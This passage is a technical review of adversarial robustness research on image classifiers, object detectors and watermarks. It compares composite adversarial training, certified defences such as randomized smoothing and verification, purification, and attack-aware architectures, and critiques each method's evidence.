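The best of the three models trained with random changes achieved about two thirds of GAT-f's gain over TRADES on semantic attacks and a little under half of it on the full attack, with slightly higher clean accuracy than GAT-f. Training on the same data raised semantic accuracy to only 12.6% from scratch but to 47.5% after noise training, which supports the decision to fine-tune GAT.

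Hsiung and colleagues conclude that order scheduling and Comp-PGD are both essential, but their ablation removes the two together, so it cannot show that each is essential. GAT-f has no scheduling and does almost as well as GAT-fs, so the benefit must come mostly from searching for harmful perturbation strengths. The ablation models may also use a different loss from the GAT models, because the appendix cites TRADES for the ablation models, while the GAT models use cross-entropy.

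### Training on a random mixture of attacks

Rowe and colleagues asked whether a model should train only on composite examples. Their method, TRADES-All, uses the TRADES loss and chooses one of three attacks for each training image, with equal probability:

- L-infinity noise alone, found with PGD;
- RT alone, the worst of ten random draws;
- both, with PGD starting from the worst of ten draws.

They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 in each way, with the same random seed and a TRADES weight of 6. The attacks are the same ones they ran on the noise-trained model, with Adaptive AutoAttack for the noise.

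| Training | No attack | Noise | RT | Union | Composite | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of noise and RT for each image | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% | 50 h |
| Composite examples only | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% | 47 h |
| TRADES-All | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% | 30 h |

TRADES-All has more than twice the composite accuracy of union training and is about one point less accurate on everything else. The model trained on noise alone keeps 3.5% accuracy against the composite attack. Compared with that model, TRADES-All loses 3.6 points against noise and 1.3 points of clean accuracy. This is a much better tradeoff than GAT's, though TRADES-All only has to cover RT in addition to noise, while GAT has to cover five additional perturbations.

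TRADES-All saves time because its random choice of attack means that it runs the RT search on two thirds of the images and PGD on two thirds. Union and composite-only training run both on every image. TRADES-All was also faster than training on noise alone, which took 35 hours. Rowe and colleagues describe it as faster than training on RT alone, but that holds only on MNIST, since RT training on CIFAR-10 took just 21 hours. All times are for one V100, so TRADES-All needed about a seventh of the GPU-hours that GAT-f took on a similar network.

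Results on MNIST are less favourable to the mixture. The table shows accuracy against the composite attack for three settings of the TRADES weight.

| Training | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of noise and RT for each image | 22.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Composite examples only | 55.6% | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| TRADES-All | 49.5% | 58.7% | 61.7% |

Composite-only training does better at the lowest weight, the two methods are level at 3, and TRADES-All leads by 3.5 points at 6. So composite examples help on both datasets, but mixing in easier ones gives a large advantage only on CIFAR-10. Rowe and colleagues call alternating schemes critical for balancing the different attacks, a stronger claim than the MNIST results justify.

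### Why would easier examples help against the hardest attack?

Surprisingly, the composite-only model does worse against the composite attack than TRADES-All, even though the composite-only model trains on nothing else. Its 39.8% accuracy against noise alone may help explain this, since a model's true composite accuracy can't exceed its true accuracy against noise. TRADES-All is more accurate against noise, at 49.5%, and also loses a smaller share of that accuracy when the attacker adds RT. The composite-only model hardly ever trained on noise applied to upright, centred images, because ten random draws of angle and shift almost never produce such an image.

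Raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 increased TRADES-All's composite accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.3% to 35.3% but reduced the composite-only model's from 25.8% to 19.4%. A stronger robustness penalty should help if the model can fit the training examples. Perhaps composite examples alone are too hard to fit, and including simpler ones helps the model learn. This is consistent with Hsiung and colleagues' experience with GAT, where they had trouble when they started with the full chain and did better after a stage of noise-only training.

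Another possibility is that the composite-only model overfitted, learning to withstand the weak ten-draw attack used in training but not the thorough one used for testing. High accuracy under attack on the training images would suggest overfitting rather than training examples that were too hard for the model.

To look for an explanation, Rowe and colleagues measured how far RT changes of various sizes moved each trained model's scores, with and without ten steps of PGD noise.

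Without noise, TRADES-All had the most stable scores of the robust models, excluding the one trained on RT, with a median distance of about 0.02 across the whole range. The undefended and RT-trained networks were even more stable under small changes, but they had almost no accuracy against the composite attack because they had no protection against noise. With noise added, TRADES-All was again the most stable. Rowe and colleagues suggest from these results that a model needs to be stable under RT, but that too much of this stability may reduce its robustness to noise.

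The analysis describes the trained models well but does not explain why mixing helps. The TRADES loss directly penalises differences between the outputs for the original and the altered image, so successful training should produce stable scores. The distance also depends on the scale of the scores, since halving every score would halve the distance without changing any classification. Rowe and colleagues call their measure a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast an output changes relative to its input, but they do not divide by the size of the change to the image. A fairer comparison would divide the distance by the gap between the two highest class scores.

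No GAT model appears to have been trained on a mixture of composite and plain noise examples. Adding plain noise examples might recover some of the 6 to 13 points GAT loses under AutoAttack, and would also shorten training.

### Is a GAT model robust to "any combination"?

According to the abstract of the CVPR paper, models trained with GAT can be robust to any combination of the tested attacks. The full attack includes every smaller combination, so this claim depends on accuracy against the full attack, which is only 21.8% for the best ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack breaks 73.5% of the images this model first classified correctly, and the rate on ImageNet is 80.3%. Noise-trained models do worse, at 95.8% and 95.5%, but the GAT models still fail on most images, so they are not robust in any practical sense.

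Combining perturbation types still does extra damage after GAT. Noise alone makes GAT-fs misclassify 43.2% of the images it gets right without an attack, and the semantic changes alone make it misclassify 18.8%. If the two effects were independent, the model would keep about 38% accuracy against both together, but it keeps only 21.8%.

GAT does worse than ordinary noise training against some smaller combinations. Hsiung and colleagues tested pairs on ImageNet that apply one semantic change and then noise. The table gives the attack success rate, so lower is better for the model.

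| Change before the noise | Trained on L-infinity noise | GAT-f |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 59.6% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 59.7% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 64.2% |

GAT-f is clearly better than the noise-trained model only when the attack includes hue. The two models are level on rotation, and GAT-f fails more often on the other three pairs. Its clean accuracy is also 2.4 points lower, which widens the gap in robust accuracy. Applying the noise first gives the same pattern, except that the noise-trained model also leads on rotation.

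This is probably because noise causes most of the errors in these pairs. Under noise alone, GAT-f misclassifies 57.9% of images and the noise-trained model 46.3%. Adding a semantic change lowers GAT-f's accuracy by at most another 6 points, but lowers the noise-trained model's by up to 26. GAT thus removes most of what the attacker gains by mixing perturbations, but it starts from a weaker defence against noise. It is more accurate than the noise-trained model once the attack includes hue or combines many changes. Under noise, brightness and contrast together, GAT-f keeps 18.4% accuracy and the noise-trained model keeps 16.2%.

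Six perturbation types can form 63 non-empty sets. Hsiung and colleagues also report results for only 11 of these sets on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet.

### The baselines and the attack

The adversarially trained baselines in the main GAT tables were all trained against either L-infinity noise or changes within a perceptual distance, and none trained specifically on hue shifts or rotations. GAT's lead over them shows, as expected, that a model does better against changes it has trained on. Isolating the value of composite examples would require comparing GAT with a union-trained model, which trains on the worst single perturbation type for each image, using the same six types and budgets. Hsiung and colleagues discuss earlier work on union training, which mostly covered several kinds of noise, but they did not include a union-trained model among their baselines.

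In Rowe and colleagues' experiment, union training achieved about a third of TRADES-All's gain over noise training against the composite attack. The random-changes ablation achieved nearly half of GAT-f's gain. These results don't show what union training would achieve with six perturbation types, but they suggest that a substantial part of the 18 points does not depend on composite examples.

GAT models are tested on almost the same attack used to train them. Both stages use CAA with identical budgets, but training uses seven steps per perturbation type and testing uses ten. The tables don't include larger angles, stronger colour changes or types not used in training, such as translations, so it is unknown how the models perform just outside their training range. Hsiung and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which usually inflates results slightly.

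The noise step in CAA is another weak point because it uses PGD. On SVHN, GAT-fs scored 54.1% against 20-step PGD and 38.2% against AutoAttack, while the TRADES model scored 53.3% and 44.2%. GAT-fs therefore looks slightly more resistant to noise under PGD but is 6 points worse under AutoAttack, and the composite figures for SVHN probably have the same bias. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack is 3 to 5 points for both the GAT models and the noise-trained ones in the table above. Replacing PGD with Adaptive AutoAttack lowered TRADES-All's composite accuracy from 40.2% to 35.3%. If GAT-fs's composite accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 21.8% to about 19%.

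Tests with an independent attack partly confirm GAT's strength. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* retrained five CIFAR-10 networks with GAT and attacked them with the perturbation sequence found by its search. Robust accuracy could still exceed 50%. On ImageNet, GAT was the most effective of five defences, ahead of ensemble adversarial training, label smoothing, fast adversarial training and a robust model adapted to a new task. The five models did not all have the same architecture, so the ranking may partly reflect the networks rather than the defences.

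The searched sequence was also stronger than CAA against these models. It raised the attack success rate by up to 5 to 10 points on CIFAR-10, and by 15 to 20 points against the ImageNet GAT model, the largest improvement for any of the five defences. CAA ran here with only two gradient steps per type, so this gap doesn't show that GAT's published accuracy is 15 to 20 points too high. However, the search used an undefended network, and a sequence tuned to the GAT model could be stronger. The test included no noise, so the full-attack figures still depend on the attack that Hsiung and colleagues designed themselves.

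### Later training methods

Few newer methods train on CAA examples. In *元微调对抗训练* ("meta fine-tuning adversarial training"), 刘, 杨 and colleagues (2025) argue that GAT loses robustness to single attacks, and the AutoAttack figures support this for noise. Their method has two branches. One continues to fine-tune a robust model against L-infinity noise, using images generated by a diffusion model, and the other trains on CAA examples. Keeping a separate source of plain noise examples is similar to the mixture in TRADES-All, so the method is worth trying on GAT's main weakness.

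Other recent work trains models on noise and colour changes in separate images. *TaFD*, from 2026, generates one adversarial example per attack type for each clean image. Its tests on CIFAR-100 show that this kind of joint training is still far from resolving the conflict between noise and colour attacks. The tests use Auto-PGD with a budget of 8/255 as the noise attack and ACE, which shifts colours across the whole image, as the colour attack. RAMP and MNG are existing methods for training against several attacks.

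| Training | L-infinity noise | Colour (ACE) |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

RAMP is as robust to noise as a model trained on noise alone but has almost no protection against recolouring, and MNG has the opposite problem. TaFD is more balanced but loses nearly half the noise robustness. A good composite attack at full budget would reduce accuracy to at most 13.6% for TaFD, 4.7% for MNG and 2.9% for RAMP. Accuracy could be well below those limits if training against separate attacks carries over poorly to mixtures, as it did on CIFAR-10 with RT.

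## Which defences do not rely on composite training, and can robustness be proved?

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's true robustness, so it can never show that the model is safe. A certificate is a proof that the model gives the same answer for every allowed change to an image, including changes no attacker has tried. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, is a lower bound on true robustness.

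### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose robustness one can calculate. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image moves this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

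R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The two probabilities have to be estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

If σ is 0.25, p_A is 99% and p_B is 1%, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. This radius covers faint noise but is too small to be useful against semantic changes. Adding 0.2 to the brightness of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by an L2 distance of 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 11.1, about 19 times the certified radius.

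### Randomising the brightness instead of the pixels

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by randomising the change itself. To certify robustness to brightness changes, its classifier shifts the brightness of each copy by a random amount instead of adding noise to each pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and the same probabilities, the formula again gives 0.58, but this is now a change in brightness and is nearly three times the budget of 0.2 that Hsiung and colleagues use.

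The method relies on transformations that Li and colleagues call resolvable, meaning that applying one twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter. For example, if an attacker brightens an image by 0.1 and the classifier then brightens it by a randomly chosen 0.3, the result is the original image brightened by 0.4. The attack therefore only shifts the distribution of random amounts, and the proof needs to bound just the effect of that shift. Gaussian blur is also resolvable, because the squared radii of two blurs add up.

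Brightness and contrast remain resolvable together. Suppose each step first adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by m. Two such steps give

m₂·(m₁·(x + b₁) + b₂) = m₁·m₂·(x + b₁ + b₂/m₁),

which is again one brightness change followed by one contrast change. The attacker's contrast factor m₁ also rescales the classifier's random brightness b₂, and the proof pays for this by assuming a smaller majority. For example, if the winning class has a probability of 99% and the attacker multiplies by 0.7, the proof can rely on only about 93%.

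Whether the certificate holds then depends on the two changes together:

√((ln m / σ)² + (m·b / τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ and τ are the standard deviations of the random contrast (on a log scale) and brightness, p is the reduced probability, and all other classes have a combined probability of at most 1 − p. With both standard deviations at 0.4, m = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the left side is about 0.96 and the right side about 1.47, so the prediction cannot change. The contrast and brightness changes share one limit, much as in an affine attack, except that their squares are added.

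Li and colleagues show that the chain remains resolvable when they add blur and translation. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it gives the same result whether it comes before or after a change of brightness or contrast.

The formulas leave out the clipping step in real attacks. If brightening raises a pixel from 0.9 to 1.1 and the software clips it to 1, lowering the brightness by 0.2 gives 0.8 instead of the original 0.9, so the property behind the proof fails. Strictly speaking, the certificate covers images with values outside the valid range but not the clipped versions that an attack such as CAA produces.

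### Why rotation is harder to certify

Two rotations of 15 degrees don't give exactly the same image as one rotation of 30 degrees. Each rotation interpolates by averaging neighbouring pixels, so rotating twice makes the image slightly blurrier. Rotation is therefore not resolvable, and randomising the angle doesn't prove robustness.

Li and colleagues use ordinary pixel noise for the smoothing and cover the range of angles piece by piece:

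1. Rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles and calculate the certified L2 radius at each.
2. Find the largest L2 distance, M, between any rotated image in the range and the nearest of these N images.
3. If M is smaller than every radius, and the classifier gives the correct answer at all N angles, the answer is correct at every angle in between.

Step 2 involves infinitely many angles, so they bound M instead of measuring it. They compare images at many further angles within each gap and calculate how fast the distance can grow between those angles. This doesn't require running the classifier, so the finer grid takes little compute and the bound works for any model. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 angles with 200 finer steps in each gap, and the calculation took less than two seconds per image on ten processes.

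Step 1 could need 5.6 million forward passes for one image, because it uses up to 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles. A CAA attack without its scheduling needs at most about 600. Li and colleagues reduce the number of passes by stopping at each angle as soon as the radius is provably large enough, and by abandoning the image at the first angle that fails.

This proof extends easily to added noise. If an attacker rotates the image and then adds noise of L2 size 0.05, the result is at most M + 0.05 from one of the N images, so the radii only have to exceed M + 0.05. But L-infinity noise of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about 35 times as much. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1.74 would require the classifier to give the same answer on more than 99.97% of the noisy copies, before accounting for the rotation.

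### How much the certificates cover

The table gives results for several compositions on 500 test images per dataset. A ±40% change in contrast and brightness means a contrast factor of 0.6 to 1.4 and a brightness shift of up to 0.4 of the pixel scale. Accuracy under attack is the lower of the accuracies under a random search and under the adaptive attacks that Li and colleagues ran.

| Dataset | Changes to one image | Certified | Same model under attack | Undefended model under attack |
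|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast and brightness ±40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur (squared radius up to 1), shift up to 5 pixels, contrast and brightness ±10% | 58.2% | 67.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10°, brightness ±10%, L2 noise 0.05 | 64.2% | 71.2% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, L2 noise 0.05 | 55.2% | 64.0% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | Contrast and brightness ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
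| ImageNet | Blur (squared radius up to 10), shift up to 10 pixels, contrast and brightness ±20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet | Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, L2 noise 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |

Certified accuracy is 3 to 15 points below accuracy under attack. A better attack or a tighter proof could close part of this gap. On CIFAR-10, the first row covers more than CAA's brightness and contrast budgets, in either order, apart from clipping.

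The smoothed models lose little certified accuracy when perturbation types are combined. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees alone, 61.4% with brightness changes added and 55.2% with noise added as well. In the same three settings, the undefended model's accuracy under attack was 21.4%, 9.0% and 0.4%. The smoothing probably helps because it randomises brightness as well as pixels, but the added changes are also small compared with those in CAA.

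Smoothing provides a guarantee but doesn't always improve accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed model kept 37.8% accuracy against rotations alone, barely more than the undefended model's 37.0%. Against changes of scale of up to 30%, the undefended model did better, with 49.8% compared with 36.4%. The method also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This makes rotations easier to bound but removes about a fifth of a square image. A smoothed model also needs more computation because it has to classify many copies of each image.

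### Writing the change as part of the network

Another approach proves robustness for an existing network without adding randomness. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, express a semantic change as an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness b and contrast c, the layer computes u = (1 + c)·x + b for each pixel and then

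ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1).

This equals u between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it, so unlike the smoothing formula, it includes clipping. Hue works similarly, because the red, green and blue values rise and fall in straight lines as the hue moves around the colour wheel.

The extended network takes b and c as inputs, with the image fixed. Existing verifiers, programs that prove properties of neural networks, can then analyse it. They replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and use these to calculate the correct class's smallest possible lead across a range of b and c values. If that lead is positive, no setting in the range changes the answer. Mohapatra and colleagues call their method Semantify-NN.

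The extra layer preserves the relationship between pixel values during a hue shift. Without it, a verifier has to treat the shift as a separate range for each pixel value, which also allows a huge number of images that no hue shift can produce. For a CIFAR-10 network with six fully connected layers, the better of two such approaches certified hue shifts of only 1.7 degrees on average. The extra layer raised this to about 21 degrees, and dividing the hue range into smaller intervals and certifying each one raised it to 58 degrees. A grid search found successful attacks at 87 degrees on average, so the true average limit is between 58 and 87 degrees.

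Rotation is again the hard case. A verifier that certifies a set of images in one pass also certifies their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. This is useful against mixtures of noise but a drawback for rotation, because the hull includes blends of upright and rotated images. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that the hull may even contain images of another class, in which case no correct network could be certified.

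The only remedy is to certify very small ranges of angles at a time. For a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, a single pass certified rotations of up to 0.006 degrees. Splitting the range into half-degree intervals, each with 100 subdivisions that share most of the calculation, raised the average to 14.8 degrees. The grid search needed 37.5 degrees to fool the same network. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where one network was certified to 46.2 degrees and the grid search needed 51.4.

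These averages may somewhat overstate robustness. Mohapatra and colleagues used randomly chosen target classes, so each certificate seems to rule out a switch to only one wrong class. Ruling out every wrong class would give a smaller angle for some images. The CIFAR-10 networks were also small, with 60% to 70% accuracy on unperturbed images.

The main Semantify-NN experiments include only one mixture, brightness with contrast, and limit contrast changes to 1%, 3% or 5%, whereas CAA allows 30%. Longer chains would need much more computation because the subdivisions multiply. If each of two perturbation types needs 100 intervals, the pair needs 10,000. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Semantify-NN certified at most 74% of MNIST images for contrast changes of 5% and brightness changes of 50%, while TSS certified 97.6% with contrast changes of 50%.

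None of these experiments certifies robustness to a hue shift combined with a rotation or noise, so they give no guarantee against the full CAA chain. Both methods date from 2019 to 2021, and newer ones may cover more combinations.

### Undoing the changes before classification

Adversarial purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. It usually relies on a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images, which can therefore estimate how natural an image looks. Earlier methods treat every attack as added noise. But warping or blurring may change pixel values so much that, under this assumption, many clean images, including some from other classes, are equally plausible originals.

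Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, assume that the defender knows the perturbation types but not their parameters. Given an attacked image x_adv, their method searches for a clean image x and parameters ε that together explain it, by minimising

(how unnatural x looks) + λ₁·(size of the perturbation ε) + λ₂·‖x_adv − f(x, ε)‖².

The function f applies the perturbation. The diffusion model supplies the first term by adding noise to x, removing it and measuring how far the result is from x. The last term requires that perturbing the clean image reproduces the attacked one. For a blurred traffic sign, the first term favours a sharp sign, and the last term rules out any sharp sign that would not look like the photograph after blurring.

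The search starts with x equal to the attacked image and ε set to no change. It then adjusts x and ε in turn, usually for 500 steps, and passes the final x to the classifier. Against a small patch placed over the image, accuracy rose from 72.3% after 200 steps to 74.2% after 500, then fell to 60.7% after 1,000.

For a mixture, f is a chain of all the perturbation types. Nan and colleagues found the weights λ₁ and λ₂ hard to tune in this case because the types interfere with each other. They therefore gave each type a learned weight w between 0 and 1 and replaced its output with

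w·f(x, ε) + (1 − w)·x.

A weight of 0 switches the type off, so a defender using this version, NAPPure-joint, does not need to know which of the four types the attacker used.

They tested it on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with an attack that combined blur, a patch, a smooth warp and L-infinity noise in one image. They reduced the strength of each perturbation to keep the signs recognisable, but do not state by how much. The table compares this attack with the full-strength warp on its own. DiffPure and LM are earlier purification methods.

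| Defence | All four types, reduced strength | Warp alone, full strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| LM | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| DiffPure | 30.0% | 21.9% |
| NAPPure | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| NAPPure-joint | 54.5% | 37.4% |

NAPPure-joint is clearly the best defence against the mixture. But the mixture is a weaker attack than the warp alone against every defence except plain NAPPure, whose result in the second column comes from a version built for warps. With all four types at full strength, a good attack would leave NAPPure-joint at no more than 37.4%. The comparison also omits adversarial training, so it does not show whether purification beats a method like GAT on such mixtures.

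The strength of the attack is also unclear. Nan and colleagues describe it as white-box and use Auto-PGD, which needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked image. Here that gradient has to pass through hundreds of search steps, each with fresh random noise. They do not explain how they calculated the gradient, so gradient masking may have inflated the accuracy.

Against L-infinity noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, NAPPure kept 82.8% accuracy, whereas the WideResNet-70-16 from the *CARBEN* leaderboard kept 66.1% under AutoAttack. Purification may be that much better, but a weak attack could also explain NAPPure's higher accuracy. An attacker could test this by averaging the gradient over several random runs, or by skipping the purification step when calculating the gradient and including it when checking the result.

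### Sending each image to a specialist

*TaFD* builds the defence into the network's architecture to try to separate the conflicting demands of noise and colour attacks. A small classifier, the router, predicts which of six groups of attacks altered the image. Selected layers of the network then filter the image's spatial frequencies accordingly and use only the parameters reserved for that group. The design is based on the observation that noise mostly changes fine detail, while recolouring changes large areas evenly.

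The tests cover up to seven noise and colour attacks, and another set of tests adds warping and an attack that uses a generative model. Each test image contains only one type of attack, so the results don't directly measure robustness to mixtures.

Mixtures are a likely weak point for this design, as for the separate models that Tramèr and Boneh considered, because the router picks only one group for each image. They may do less damage here because the six groups share most of the network's layers.

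Unlike many defences, TaFD was tested against an attacker who knows how it works. The choice of a group has no useful gradient, so the attack used a smooth substitute to calculate gradients. A further experiment on CIFAR-100 rewarded the attacker for misleading the router as well as the main classifier. As this reward grew, the router became wrong almost every time for L-infinity noise and ReColorAdv, but accuracy never fell below its level under the ordinary attack. The explanation in *TaFD* is that noise becomes less harmful when it has to resemble another type of attack, and that the attacker's two goals conflict.

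That explanation applies to an attacker who must do both jobs with one perturbation. A composite attacker could use a mild colour shift to send the image to the colour specialist and the full noise budget to fool that specialist. *TaFD* does not test this attack, which would be easy to run because both parts already exist.

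## Does composite training work for object detectors and watermarks?

Training on mixed perturbations has improved both object detectors and hidden watermarks, but the evidence differs from that for classifiers. The detectors were trained on two kinds of perturbation at once, but each test used only one kind of attack. The watermarks were tested on chains of two edits, taken from a fixed list rather than chosen by an attacker searching for the worst chain.

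### Patches and faint noise in one training image

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. A person can hide from some detectors by carrying a printed patch or wearing clothes with an adversarial pattern. Faint noise over the whole image is of little use to them because they cannot control every pixel a camera records.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, nevertheless trained detectors on strong patches and faint noise together. They alter a training image in four steps:

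1. Place a square patch at a random position inside an object's box. A fixed position would give away where the box is. Each box has only a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also learns from unpatched objects.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 in which the loss has the largest average gradient.
3. Change the pixel values in those squares by up to 64/255.
4. Add noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

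If the box is square, the 32 small squares cover about 8% of it. Both changes are additions at full budget, so their order doesn't matter.

The method takes much less computation than GAT because a single backward pass updates the detector, the patch and the noise. Training reuses each batch eight times so that the perturbations can build up. Training the Faster R-CNN detector this way took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for whole-image noise alone.

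### Why the detector needed both

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested how well their detectors found people under three attacks with full access to the model. AdvPatch optimises a patch, AdvTexture covers a person's clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers them with a pattern that looks like ordinary camouflage. For the two clothing attacks, the researchers rendered a 3D figure in the adversarial outfit against photographs of real scenes.

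The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. All five rows are for Faster R-CNN, with the first two from the main comparison and the other three from the ablation.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
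| Whole-image noise alone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected small squares and noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not help, even against a patch attack. In a variant with 16 small squares, doubling the patch's side length cut the detector's score against AdvTexture, an adversarial clothing attack, from 50.8 to 24.6 and its score against AdvPatch from 78.3 to 63.4. The researchers guess that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Faint noise can cover the whole object and still leave it recognisable.

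Adding noise to square patches raised all three scores. This combination beat noise alone against AdvPatch but did worse than noise alone against both clothing attacks. The large gains against clothing came from choosing the small squares by gradient. When the researchers chose them at random, the AdvTexture score was only 14.2. They did not train on gradient-selected squares without noise, so the ablation does not show how much the final version depends on the noise.

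The 29.7% improvement against AdvTexture reported in the abstract is in percentage points. The score nearly doubled, from 30.5 to 60.2, in the main comparison. The same method scores 63.3 in the ablation, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Ten defences without adversarial training, such as filters meant to mask the patch, scored at most 6.0 against either clothing attack. The method also helped two other detectors, although less evenly. DN-DETR, for example, reached 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. In four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, the trained Faster R-CNN detected the people in most frames, but the paper gives no detection rate.

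No test image combined a patch with whole-image noise, so the results don't measure how the detector would do against the mixture it trained on, which is the main test for GAT. They do show that composite training can protect against single attacks missing from the training set.

### An attacker that learns which edits to chain

A watermarking system has two networks. An embedder hides a string of bits in an image, and an extractor reads them back, for instance to check whether an AI system made the image. An attack edits the watermarked image, for example by cropping, blurring or compressing it, and succeeds if the extractor misreads the bits.

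Developers usually train both networks together and apply simulated edits between them. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) calls this the most widely adopted strategy and notes that edits missing from the training set may still greatly reduce accuracy. Random edits also waste training time on easy cases, according to Satheesh, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Adversarial Training for Robust Visual Watermarking*. They replace the random choice with an attacker, a small network with about 800,000 trainable parameters. Their method, compositional adversarial training (CAT), builds a chain of edits as follows:

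1. A pretrained vision model summarises the current image, and the attacker combines this summary with a memory of its earlier choices.
2. The attacker gives every type of edit a score and draws one at random, favouring high scores.
3. The method applies that edit at a random strength within a set range.
4. For a chain of two, the attacker looks at the edited image and repeats the process. It may pick the same type again.

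The choice of an edit, like the order of attacks, has no gradient. CAT therefore computes the result of every edit, passes on only the chosen one, and calculates the gradient as if it had passed on a weighted average of them all. CAA's scheduler also uses a weighted average, but it starts its search for an order from scratch in each attack, whereas CAT's attacker keeps what it has learned from earlier images.

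A single backward pass adjusts the embedder and extractor to reduce reading errors and, with the sign of the gradient reversed, adjusts the attacker to increase them. This adds 20% to 30% to the training time. The chains stop at two edits because longer ones either required much weaker edits or ruined the image.

Satheesh and colleagues state their objective as a maximum over the edits, their order and their strengths, but their method, CAT, draws the strengths at random. GAT-f tunes the strengths without learning the order and nearly matches the version that learns the order, so tuning the strengths might improve CAT too.

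### What the watermark gains

Satheesh and colleagues measure the share of bits read correctly, p, and convert it into a capacity, the number of bits that the watermark can reliably carry:

capacity = (bits hidden) × (1 − H(p)), with H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

A 128-bit watermark has a capacity of about 50 bits when p is 85% and 91 bits when p is 95%. At 50%, the extractor does no better than chance, so the capacity is zero.

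The table gives average capacity for three watermarking systems on 1,000 test images. Random training uses the same number of edits as CAT but chooses them without an attacker. The first two columns of results are for systems trained on single edits, and the last two are for systems trained on chains of two edits.

| System (bits hidden) | Single edits, random | Single edits, CAT | Two edits, random | Two edits, CAT |
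|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSeal 0.0 (96) | 81.1 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (256) | 106.4 | 125.6 | 96.1 | 108.3 |
| PixelSeal (128) | 56.2 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 107.7 |

The largest capacity gain, 63.5% for PixelSeal on single edits, came with a rise in bit accuracy from 84.9% to 92.5%. For VideoSeal 1.0 on two edits, capacity rose by 12.7% while bit accuracy fell from 82.9% to 82.7%. Capacity gives more weight to improvements near 100%, so a system can gain capacity by reading some images almost perfectly while doing worse on others.

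The tests on chains use weaker edits than the tests on single edits, with rotations of at most 10 degrees instead of 90, for example. PixelSeal's higher capacity on two edits therefore does not mean that chains are easier to withstand.

These results show that training with a learned attacker works better than training with random edits, but not how much training on chains improves on training on single edits. In a further experiment, PixelSeal trained with CAT on single edits did better on chains than PixelSeal trained on random single edits. CAT also mostly did better in the reverse test, with training on chains and testing on single edits. Neither experiment shows what chains add, because neither compares CAT trained on chains with CAT trained on single edits.

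The tests are also milder than an attack because they apply a fixed grid of edits and average the results instead of keeping the worst one for each image. It is unclear whether they include both orders of each pair, because the protocol description mentions ordered pairs in one place and unordered pairs in another.

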